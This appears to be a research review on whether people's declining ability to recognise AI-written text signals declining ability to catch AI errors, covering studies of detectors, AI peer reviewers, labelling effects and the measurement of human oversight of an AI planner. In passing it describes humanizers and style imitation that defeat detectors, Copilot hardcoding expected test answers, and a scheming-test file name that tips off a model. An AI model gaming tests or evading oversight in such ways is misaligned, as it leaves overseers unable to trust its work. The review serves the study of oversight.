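### Short texts and made-to-order falsehoods

Most of the texts in these studies were short. A reader can take in a tweet or a 45-word medical answer at once, while an error in a long plan may lie in how one step affects another. A long text also gives readers more evidence about its author, so length could change scores for detecting both authorship and errors, not necessarily in the same direction.

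The models were also old. The experiments with tweets and medical answers used GPT-3, and the most recent models in the JudgeGPT studies and the South African news study were versions of GPT-4o. The physics proposals are the main exception, but there is no figure for how often readers caught errors in them.

In several studies, researchers also asked the model to produce the falsehoods, including GPT-3's tweets against climate science and GPT-4's invented muscle fields. A reviewer of AI work mostly faces errors that a model makes when asked for correct work. Loth and colleagues checked their AI texts for factual consistency so that readers would not be reacting to hallucinations. That was sensible for a study of how people perceive style, but it removed the errors that matter most for oversight. The programming and drug-information studies are exceptions, since they used ChatGPT's own mistakes.

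None of these studies followed both rates over several model generations. The JudgeGPT project comes closest, because its readers judged texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on both sliders. The April paper gives each model's average authenticity rating, but that average combines real and fake items, and a catch rate requires the fake items alone. Someone with access to the archived data could calculate each model's catch rate. The estimates would be rough, because the August paper has only 324 judgements of GPT-3.5's texts and 343 of GPT-4o's. If half of those judgements were of fake texts, a difference of less than about ten points between the two models' catch rates would be indistinguishable from chance.

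## AI systems as judges of authorship and of errors

While untrained readers have become worse at recognising AI text, AI systems have become much better at it. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model read one document at a time, with a plain prompt and no tools or sample texts. Average accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 61 models with a score on a general index of AI capability, accuracy correlated strongly with that score (r = 0.94).

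The prompt also asked who had come up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including the claims, the events and how to organise them. The prose is the words used to say it. A person can write up a model's ideas, and a model can write up a person's, so there are four kinds of document. Claude Fable 5.2 judged them as follows:

| Ideas by | Prose by | Prose judged correctly | Ideas judged correctly |
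|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Human | 100% | 98% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Human | AI | 81.2% | 99.3% |

In one example, a person had retold a model's story about a lantern and a firefly. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to an AI because the story made stock choices and stated its moral. It attributed the prose to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Blunders could reveal that GPT-3 had written a text, but here the clumsy wording suggested a human writer.

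AI text has meanwhile become harder for AI judges to recognise, but the judges have improved faster. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, sorted 15 models into three generations. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, then judged all the models' texts and 1,000 human ones. The table shows average accuracy with equal numbers of human and AI texts:

| AI texts written by | Judges from 2023 to early 2024 | Judges from 2024–25 | Judges from 2026 |
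|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2023 to early 2024 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Models from 2024–25 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| Models from 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |

The judges from 2024–25 lost about four points when the newest models wrote the texts, much as human readers lose accuracy when a new model comes out. Replacing those judges with models from 2026 raised accuracy on the same texts by 34 points. The newer judges were not just quicker to answer "AI", since their false-alarm rate fell from 36.5% to 3.6%. On the newest texts, the pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for the judges from 2024–25 and 2.9 for those from 2026. (The oldest group contains only two models, so its figures are less certain.)

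Models may have seen public test documents during training, which would make recognition easier. Desai and colleagues checked for this with 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Accuracy on these stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in their main collection.

### Polished, imitated and disguised text

Fable 5.2's lowest score on prose was 81%, for texts with human ideas and AI prose. It averaged about 99% on prose in the other groups. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of 2% of the words. Some of the mistakes are therefore disagreements about what counts as AI writing.

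Light editing also causes trouble for commercial detectors trained to recognise AI text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the wording of 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% and 49%. A university that allows students to polish their English with AI would wrongly accuse many of them if it treated these flags as proof of cheating.

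These detectors do much worse on disguised text. Karr and colleagues also had the model write new abstracts from the full articles, then ran all its output through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. The detectors flagged between 56% and 87% of the model's abstracts before this step, depending on the detector and the period, and 4% or fewer afterwards. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised abstracts kept their scientific meaning. A humanizer can nearly eliminate authorship detection without correcting any errors in the text, and it might add new ones.

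A model can also evade detectors by imitating a particular writer. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by each of 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of AI passages written from a basic prompt, but 10% to 18% of the imitations and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. The detectors were June 2026 versions, and the results don't show how well the general-purpose models that Desai and colleagues tested would detect these imitations.

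### Errors planted in research papers

AI systems also review research papers for errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. His first set of errors was too easy for the models, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting important text. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

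Combining different systems clearly helps, but the combination still missed seven of the 100 errors, far more than chance would produce. If the eleven systems whose scores Litvak lists had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. Some errors must therefore be hard for every system, and adding more reviewers of the same kind may not catch them. Running the same model three times did not help.

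Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, while Reviewer3 made 125 comments. Some of the other comments probably identified real problems in the original papers, but GPT-5.5's catch rate may be higher partly because it criticises more readily.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and gave twelve review systems both the altered papers and unaltered copies. In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with automatic checks, caught the most errors, at 71%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with long instructions caught the most, at 81%.

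The errors came in three levels of severity. In numerical errors, for example, a subtle one changed the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, and a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. The table gives average catch rates, leaving out two small systems that caught almost nothing:

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
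|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The systems generally caught more blatant errors than subtle ones, but still missed many blatant ones. In the general category, detection dips for errors between subtle and blatant because the "subtle" errors include typos, which are easier to notice than a method that doesn't match the results. The three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

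For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of the unaltered papers were clearly wrong, according to a checking procedure that relied mostly on other AI models. This figure can't be combined with the catch rates to calculate d′, which requires the share of sound papers that a reviewer flags. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. Of those made by the stronger systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

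Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when told only to write a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check. It had the same tools both times, but without the detailed instructions it just read each paper and replied. With them, it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims.

### Choosing the sounder of two experiments

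An error in an experiment plan may not contradict anything else in the plan. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested detection of such errors with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with a planted flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical change affected only 2% of the text.

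The models had to choose the sounder design in each pair. They saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if they chose the original design both times, so guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months earlier, scored 43%. AI judges are therefore improving at finding errors too, although part of the gap could come from Ebadian and colleagues removing pairs that some models had already solved.

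A reviewer usually has only one design, without a sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had models score each design on its own, and counted how often the original scored higher. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse than when it saw both designs together.

These scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because the selection made the test harder and reviewers with graduate training in machine learning confirmed a real flaw in only an estimated 86% of the pairs. However, each design had a single planted flaw, while a real plan may have several that interact.

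The models often identified the relevant problem but judged it acceptable. One preferred a design that leaked information it should have withheld, because the design disclosed the leak. Others treated common practice as proof of soundness, or extra detail as a sign of rigour. Specific detail can also mislead judges of authorship. Yuan and colleagues found that several models cited specific detail more often when they mistook AI text for human writing than when they recognised the text as AI-written.

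### The same models on both tasks

Three models appear in both the authorship test by Yuan and colleagues and the error test by Zubeldia and colleagues. The authorship column averages each model's accuracy over texts by all 15 writers:

| Model | Authorship judged correctly | Planted errors caught with a one-sentence prompt | Planted errors caught with long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 11–12% | 37–51% |
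| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 61–64% | 61–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 37–44% | 53–72% |

The ranges cover the two fields of research. All three models scored close to the maximum on authorship but missed between a fifth and nearly nine-tenths of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of all 15 models on authorship but caught the fewest errors of these three.

The table shows that a judge can be almost perfect at recognising authorship on one realistic set of texts and still miss many errors in another. The percentages don't show that finding errors is the harder task. The authorship texts were mostly a few hundred words long, while the errors were spread through whole papers, and the catch rates leave out false alarms. Either task can also be made easy or hard. Litvak's first errors were too easy for the models, and a humanizer made AI text nearly impossible for commercial detectors to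 recognise.

### Errors that leave no trace on the page

Omissions show most clearly why skill at recognising authorship need not help with finding errors. Every sentence of a text can carry evidence about who wrote it, so deleting one sentence from a 1,000-word treatment plan leaves nearly all of that evidence in place. But if the deleted sentence told staff to stop a blood thinner before surgery, the plan is now dangerous, even though every remaining sentence is true.

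The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statements about preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan before collecting the data) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. No system flagged the missing statements, perhaps because plenty of honest papers lack them. Litvak does not say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the systems' catch rate for omissions is unknown. He also cites *AbsenceBench*, an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given the original document.

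Misreported citations are similarly hard to catch. In one astrophysics paper, Zubeldia and colleagues changed a figure quoted from another study from 14.3% to 16.5%. The new figure looks just as plausible, so only someone who knows or looks up the other study can see that it is wrong. With long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, whose literature the models seem to have learned better. Skepthical, which retrieves the cited papers, caught 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning.

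When the error is an omission, there may be no cited paper to retrieve, but a checklist could supply some of the missing information. In *Tampered ML*, telling models which category of flaw to look for substantially improved their choices on the harder pairs. This suggests that a list of required elements might help a reviewer notice a missing one, though Ebadian and colleagues did not test omissions separately. A checklist covers only what its writers thought to include, so it may be least useful for a plan unlike any they have seen.

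## When a fall in authorship detection is evidence about errors

Some errors leave visible signs in a text, and the same signs can reveal that an AI wrote it. The detection rates for authorship and errors may therefore move together in practice, although they don't have to.

### Errors that reveal the machine

Some errors make a text look machine-written, such as contradictions, quotations from interviews that never took place and citations of books that don't exist. If a new model stops making these errors, readers may both identify AI authorship less often and find fewer errors.

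Some Amazon reviewers use clues of this kind. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analyses 863 critical reviews of bestsellers, about 4% of which accuse the book of being AI-written. The accusers complain much more than the other reviewers about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (0.78). Some cite concrete evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or ChatGPT replies pasted into the text. Others use "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing. Nobody established who wrote the books, and a shallow book needn't contain false statements, so the reviews mainly show that readers associate poor quality with AI.

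Readers who take a weakness in a text as a sign of AI can be misled. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 33 readers with a background in machine learning or a related field judged whether a research paper's abstract was written by a person, written by AI, or written by a person and edited by AI. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, when guessing would give about 33. One reader noticed a real weakness in an abstract, its lack of results, and took it as a sign of AI, but a person had written the abstract.

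Even an error that no person would make may not reveal that an AI wrote the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 programmers, mostly students, to repair code by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot had given a lion feathers in one program, and in another it had copied the expected answers for the sample problem into the code instead of computing them. Some participants called such mistakes ridiculous. Yet of the 14 who hadn't been told where the code came from, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised a language model wrote it.

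Many serious errors offer no clue to the author at all:

| Error | Who can notice it | Does it suggest an AI author? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction, nonsense, a pasted prompt | Anyone who reads closely | Often |
| Invented quotation or reference | Someone who looks it up | Yes, but only after the reader has found the error |
| Wrong dose, misquoted figure | Someone who knows or looks up the right one | Hardly, because people make the same slip |
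| Missing treatment or safeguard | Someone who works out what the text should contain | No |

Clues that reveal both AI authorship and errors probably explain part of the early fall in authorship detection, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 still wrote obvious nonsense. They can't explain the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5 that Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues measured, because every answer in that experiment was correct.

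### More capable models as a common cause

The two rates could also fall together because more capable models both write more naturally and make subtler errors, even if neither change causes the other. A fall in authorship detection would then be some evidence that error detection is falling too.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that error detection is falling. Suppose also that authorship detection would fall with probability 0.95 if error detection were falling, and with probability 0.80 if it were not. After learning that authorship detection has fallen, the person should believe that error detection is falling with probability

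(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54.

The belief moves from 50% to only about 54% because the fall was likely either way. The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.2 here.

These numbers are only illustrative, but there are good reasons to set the second one high. A persona prompt, a humanizer or a change in the usual length of answers can each lower authorship detection without affecting the errors. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, always starting from 50%:

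| Chance of the fall if error detection is falling | Chance of the fall if it is not | Belief after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 47% |

The last row might fit a planner whose best plans are easy to recognise as AI-written but hard to check. A fall in authorship detection would then be slight evidence that reviewers are still catching errors.

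To justify a larger ratio, researchers would have to rule out other causes of the fall. They could keep the prompts, readers and kind of text the same, which would make a change in style alone a less likely explanation. They could also measure authorship detection separately on sound and flawed texts. If it fell only on the flawed texts, readers would probably have lost clues that came from errors. The best evidence would be a record of authorship and error detection rates over many model generations, because researchers could then count how often authorship detection fell while error detection did not.

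More studies of the same fall would add little evidence about errors. Ten studies would make it more certain that authorship detection has fallen, but they wouldn't change how likely the fall was under each assumption. Someone who treated each study as new evidence about errors, and so applied the ratio of 1.2 ten times, would wrongly arrive at a belief of about 85%.

With the original numbers, steady authorship detection would have been more informative. It had a probability of 0.05 if error detection was falling and 0.20 if not, so it would have lowered the belief from 50% to 20%.

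### Checks that readers reserve for AI

A reader who can't recognise AI content may fail to apply the checks they keep for it, and so miss errors. Programmers report having such checks. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), some 240 code reviewers described how they verify difficult logic in a proposed change. For a person's code, 52.6% said they sometimes trust the author's reasoning, while only 15.0% would trust an AI's output if it passed the tests. More reviewers run or inspect tests for AI code than for human code (65.0% against 52.1%), and more rewrite some of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). About half said they scrutinise AI code more strictly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' published comments, likewise proposes that scepticism towards AI code makes reviews deeper, slower and more effective.

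Tang and colleagues tested how well programmers fix bugs when they don't know that an AI wrote the code. The 14 participants who had been told that Copilot wrote it fixed 57.7% of the bugs, and the other 14 fixed 44.6%. With so few people, the difference only just reached statistical significance. The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload.

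These figures give a rough idea of how strong this route is. Three of the 14 uninformed participants realised that an AI had written the code. If those three did as well as the informed group, the other 11 must have fixed about 41% of the bugs:

(3 × 57.7% + 11 × 41%) / 14 ≈ 44.6%.

Recognising the source then raises the share of bugs programmers fix by about 17 percentage points. If the share of programmers who recognise AI code fell by ten points, the share of bugs fixed across all programmers would fall by about 1.7 points. This effect is small, and labelling the code as AI-written would remove it.

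When reviewers check text more strictly because they suspect AI wrote it, whether AI text gets those checks depends on the hit rate (the share of AI texts they flag), not on sensitivity (how well they distinguish AI text from human text). A reviewer who suspects AI everywhere cannot tell the two apart, but still applies the stricter checks to every AI text, while also spending extra time on human work. Authorship scores can therefore fall to chance without any loss of checking, provided readers respond to their uncertainty by becoming more suspicious. If they instead assume that a person wrote everything, they won't apply the stricter checks to any AI text.

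It's less clear that a label makes professional reviewers check more effectively. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label naming a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes did not make the shorter jumps between resting points that usually accompany more detailed reading. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score how many participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

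In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note stated whether the code's author had used AI, and the engineers' ratings and number of comments were about the same either way. They did rate the code lower when its author had a junior job title. The number of comments doesn't show how many bugs the engineers caught, since a comment can be about something else, and some engineers may have overlooked the note. But 97.8% of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so they may no longer have had a separate standard for AI-assisted code.

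*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label once nearly every change carries it. Where that happens, reviewers treat all code alike, so it no longer matters much whether they can recognise AI code. Whether this helps them catch errors depends on which standard they keep.

### When a label makes readers more lenient or more suspicious

Knowing that an AI produced something can also make people correct it less. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers said the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and each teacher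 then gave their own grade.

When the proposed grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair grade if they believed the proposal came from an AI rather than a colleague, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference was about 14%, with averages of 1.58 points from the fair grade for the AI and 1.38 for a colleague. When the proposed grade was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference, with averages of 1.81 points for the AI and 1.93 for a colleague.

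In this case, teachers who couldn't tell that an AI had graded the exercise would presumably have corrected the low grade more fully, so worse authorship detection would have improved oversight. But the teachers didn't have to find the error, because the list of right and wrong answers showed it. The experiment measures how willing they were to overrule the grade.

The teachers also may not have been deferring to the AI. A larger gap in the first case and a smaller one in the second both mean lower grades, so the AI label may have made teachers stricter, though the second difference could be chance. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers believing that the AI grader was more able. But they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases, which makes that explanation doubtful.

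A general shift towards strictness or suspicion is a change in response bias. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of flawed plans and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Warned that an AI wrote the plans, the same reviewer catches 57% and wrongly flags 20%. The d′ is about 1.0 both times, so the reviewer has become more suspicious but no better at separating flawed plans from sound ones. The warning still prevents some harm, but it also doubles the false alarms, which don't show up in a study that counts only catches.

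*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each group were false. When the AI images were labeled, people rejected 84.9% of the false claims that appeared with them, up from 82.1% without labels. But people also believed fewer of the true claims with AI images, and more of the false claims with human-made images, which mostly carried no label. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished true claims from false ones, fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

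The participants seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim instead of a reason to examine it. Their overall leaning towards "false" didn't change, so an average over all the posts would have hidden the effect. The drop in d′ was barely significant, and one of the two groups with labels saw some incorrect labels. The label carried no information about truth in this experiment, because true and false claims were equally common with AI images. Where AI content is false more often than human content, treating the label as a verdict would catch more falsehoods.

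Lower trust in a labelled source is poor evidence of better error detection. Butler and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI. This loss of trust can affect good work as well as bad. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI Decreases Believability* that people already leaned slightly towards judging online news false. They warn that badly designed lessons about AI could further reduce belief in genuine news.

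Labels don't always lower trust, either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found no loss of persuasiveness among 1,601 Americans. Akpinar and colleagues told a second group of readers how each abstract had been produced. Compared with the group that had to guess, these readers gave higher average trust ratings to human abstracts (0.78 versus 0.38 on a scale from −2 to 2) and AI-edited ones (0.83 versus 0.28). The two groups' ratings were almost the same for abstracts written entirely by AI (0.54 versus 0.51).

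### Polish as a sign of accuracy

Readers often treat good writing as a sign that the content is right, as some participants in the Stack Overflow experiment did with ChatGPT's wrong answers. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 11 of 28 programmers praised the style of Copilot's code, which had clear names and plenty of comments. Several programmers thought its mistakes lay more in the logic than in the details. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 158 reviewers explained why they found AI code harder to approve than a person's. Forty-six said it can look right and still be wrong, and 25 said the tests or explanations that come with it can be weak or misleading.

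Citations can have a similar effect, because they suggest that someone has already checked the claim. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbots' answers in three rounds of different tasks. The researchers report that the errors shifted from plain factual slips to distortions hidden behind fluent wording, orderly structure and plausible citations. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on these surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well presented. The researchers changed the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so the shift doesn't show that the models had changed.

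If newer models write better, this habit should make their errors harder to catch. Whether better writing also makes AI authorship harder to recognise depends on whether readers associate polish with humans or with AI. The Czech readers who got no feedback tended to take the more readable passage for the human one. For readers like them, more polish lowers detection of both authorship and errors. But the programmers in the Stack Overflow experiment recognised ChatGPT partly by its formal style. For them, more polish makes AI authorship easier to recognise, even as it makes errors harder to catch.

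Authorship detection can also fall because a model writes less smoothly. GPT-4.5 passed as human far more often with a persona that used slang than without one. Readers who trust polished writing would presumably trust slangy writing less and might check its claims more carefully.

### Conditions that make the inference reasonable

A fall in authorship detection is a good warning that readers are also missing more errors when the content carries no label, signs of its errors are visible in the text, and readers check carefully only if they suspect AI. For example, a newspaper editor might buy articles from freelancers without knowing which of them used AI. She calls the people quoted only when an article seems AI-written, and stilted quotations are one thing that makes her suspicious.

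Suppose 100 of the AI-written articles each contain an invented quotation. She recognises 60 of them as AI, and her telephone calls expose 90% of the inventions in those. In the other 40, she notices 20% of the inventions by reading. She catches 54 + 8 = 62 in total. A newer model then writes more natural quotations. She recognises only 40 of 100 such articles, where her calls still expose 90% of the inventions, and she notices only 10% in the 60 she doesn't suspect. She now catches 36 + 6 = 42. Authorship detection and error detection have both fallen by 20 points, so anyone who had measured only authorship detection would have been right to worry about missed errors.

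If the freelancers had to declare their use of AI and did so honestly, she would phone about all 100 articles and catch 90 inventions with either model. She would also catch 90 if she phoned about every article, whoever wrote it. If the problem were an omission, such as leaving out the accused person's denial, neither a stilted sentence nor a call to confirm the quotations would reveal it.

The reviewer of an AI planner already knows that an AI wrote the plans, and the most dangerous flaws in them may barely show on the surface. For that reviewer, people getting worse at recognising unlabelled AI text is evidence about errors mainly through the common cause, and on the numbers above it justifies a change of about four percentage points.

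## What to measure when people review an AI planner's plans

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that plans and runs laboratory experiments. When the agent proposes a series of experiments, a panel shows the scientist the goal, the method, the samples the agent may use and the number of injections it may make into the instrument. The scientist can approve or deny the plan, and nothing runs without approval. Once the scientist approves, the agent works without asking again, while software checks every submission against what the scientist approved. The scientist knows from the start that an AI wrote the plan, so skill at recognising AI writing doesn't help them decide whether the plan is good enough to run.

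### How many flawed plans get through

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 plans, of which 50 are flawed, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound plans | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All plans | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 approved plans, 20 are flawed, or 2.3%. Without any review, 5% would be. In general, the flawed share of approved plans is

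b(1 − H) / [b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F)],

where b is the share of all plans that are flawed, H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The formula contains no figure for authorship detection. Whether the reviewer could pick out AI plans every time or only half the time, the same 20 flawed plans would get through.

Organisations may find it easier to record how often reviewers reject plans, but the rejection rate is a poor measure of the errors they catch. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. The reviewer in the example rejects 125 plans and catches 30 flawed ones. Someone who rejected 125 plans at random would have the same rejection rate but would catch only about six.

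Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it.

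How strict a reviewer should be depends on the stakes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a standard result from signal detection theory, the theory behind d′, to find the best threshold. A reviewer should flag a plan if what they see in it is at least β times as likely in a flawed plan as in a sound one, where

β = (share sound / share flawed) × (cost of rejecting a sound plan / cost of approving a flawed one).

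If 5% of plans are flawed and approving a flawed plan is as bad as rejecting a sound one, β is 19, so the reviewer should flag only plans that look very suspicious. If approving a flawed plan is 100 times as bad, β drops to 0.19. At that lower threshold, the reviewer in the example, whose d′ is about 1.5, would flag about 97% of the flawed plans and 62% of the sound ones (assuming normal curves of equal width). Fewer than two flawed plans would get through, but nearly 600 sound ones would be flagged. The catch rate would rise entirely because of the lower threshold, with d′ unchanged.

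### Plans that no person would have written

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sae Dol. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but about 100 moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played the move. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. If AlphaGo would choose such a move even one time in ten, it is 1,000 times as likely as a person to play it.

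The move was therefore easy to attribute to a machine, but experts still misjudged it. Their mistake was a false alarm, but people who can't see why one strange move is good may also fail to see why another is bad. If each new planner produces more plans of this kind, authorship detection will rise while error detection falls.

Machine play in chess is also recognisable. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) explains that one can look for cheats by comparing a player's moves with those people usually make. But stronger play doesn't always look less human. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), versions of the program Stockfish chose the same move as a human player 33% to 41% of the time, and the version that searched 15 moves deep matched people more often than those that searched one or five moves deep. A better planner could likewise write plans that look more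 human, so the two trends needn't diverge.

There are other reasons to expect a planner's errors to become harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that do safety research on their successors. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, or make mistakes that people wouldn't make. For example, an agent might write a test of whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and name the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model know it is being tested. Because a human researcher is unlikely to do that, the file name is a clue to AI authorship, but a reviewer may also not think to check it.

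### Building a time series

To find out whether people are getting worse at catching a planner's errors, researchers would have to repeat the same test with each model generation. The experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) could serve as a starting point. The researchers showed 214 people five GPT-4o plans for writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Two plans were sound, and the other three each had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The researchers scored acceptance of flawed plans separately from rejection of sound ones.

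The experiment also tested whether answering questions about a plan helps people review it. People who had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted flawed plans less often than people who had to imagine a key step failing or changing, but not significantly less often than people who got no questions. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants ranked the groups' accuracy in the opposite order, so it is unclear whether the questions helped. Each kind of error appeared in only one task, so the experiment can't show which kind is hardest to catch.

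A series over several model generations would need more controls:

| Control | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Recruit reviewers from the same pool and train them in the same way | A less skilled group makes the new planner's errors look harder |
| Keep the tasks, time and tools the same | Harder tasks or hurried reviews look like subtler errors |
| Don't tell reviewers which model wrote a plan | Reviewers relax because the newest model has a good reputation |
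| Include both planted and natural errors | Reviewers get better only at the kinds of error that researchers plant |
| Include sound plans, some of them strange | Reviewers catch more errors only because they reject more plans |
| Grade errors by kind and severity | A changing mix of errors looks like a change in reviewers' skill |

Groups of reviewers recruited from the same pool may still differ in skill. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, warns that such differences make these experiments hard to compare over time. Researchers could allow for this by giving every new group some of the first planner's plans alongside the new planner's. Suppose the first group catches 60% of the errors in the first planner's plans, and the next group catches 50% of those same errors and 45% of the new planner's. Of the 15-point drop from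 60% to 45%, ten points come from the change of reviewers and five from the change of planner.

Keeping the tools the same shows how hard the new planner's errors are to find. In practice, though, reviewers will use the newest AI tools, which are getting better at finding errors, so it would make sense to test a second group with current tools. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about job tests that permit AI use, recommends measuring how well the AI does each task alone, and again whenever the model changes. Without those measurements, a better tool could hide a decline in the reviewers' own skill.

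Planted errors are known in advance, so it is easy to calculate the share that reviewers catch, but the planner might never make those errors. Natural errors are realistic, but someone has to find them before the reviewers' catch rate can be measured. If reviewers kept catching 60% of planted errors while their catch rate for natural errors fell, the planted errors would no longer be a good model of the planner's mistakes.

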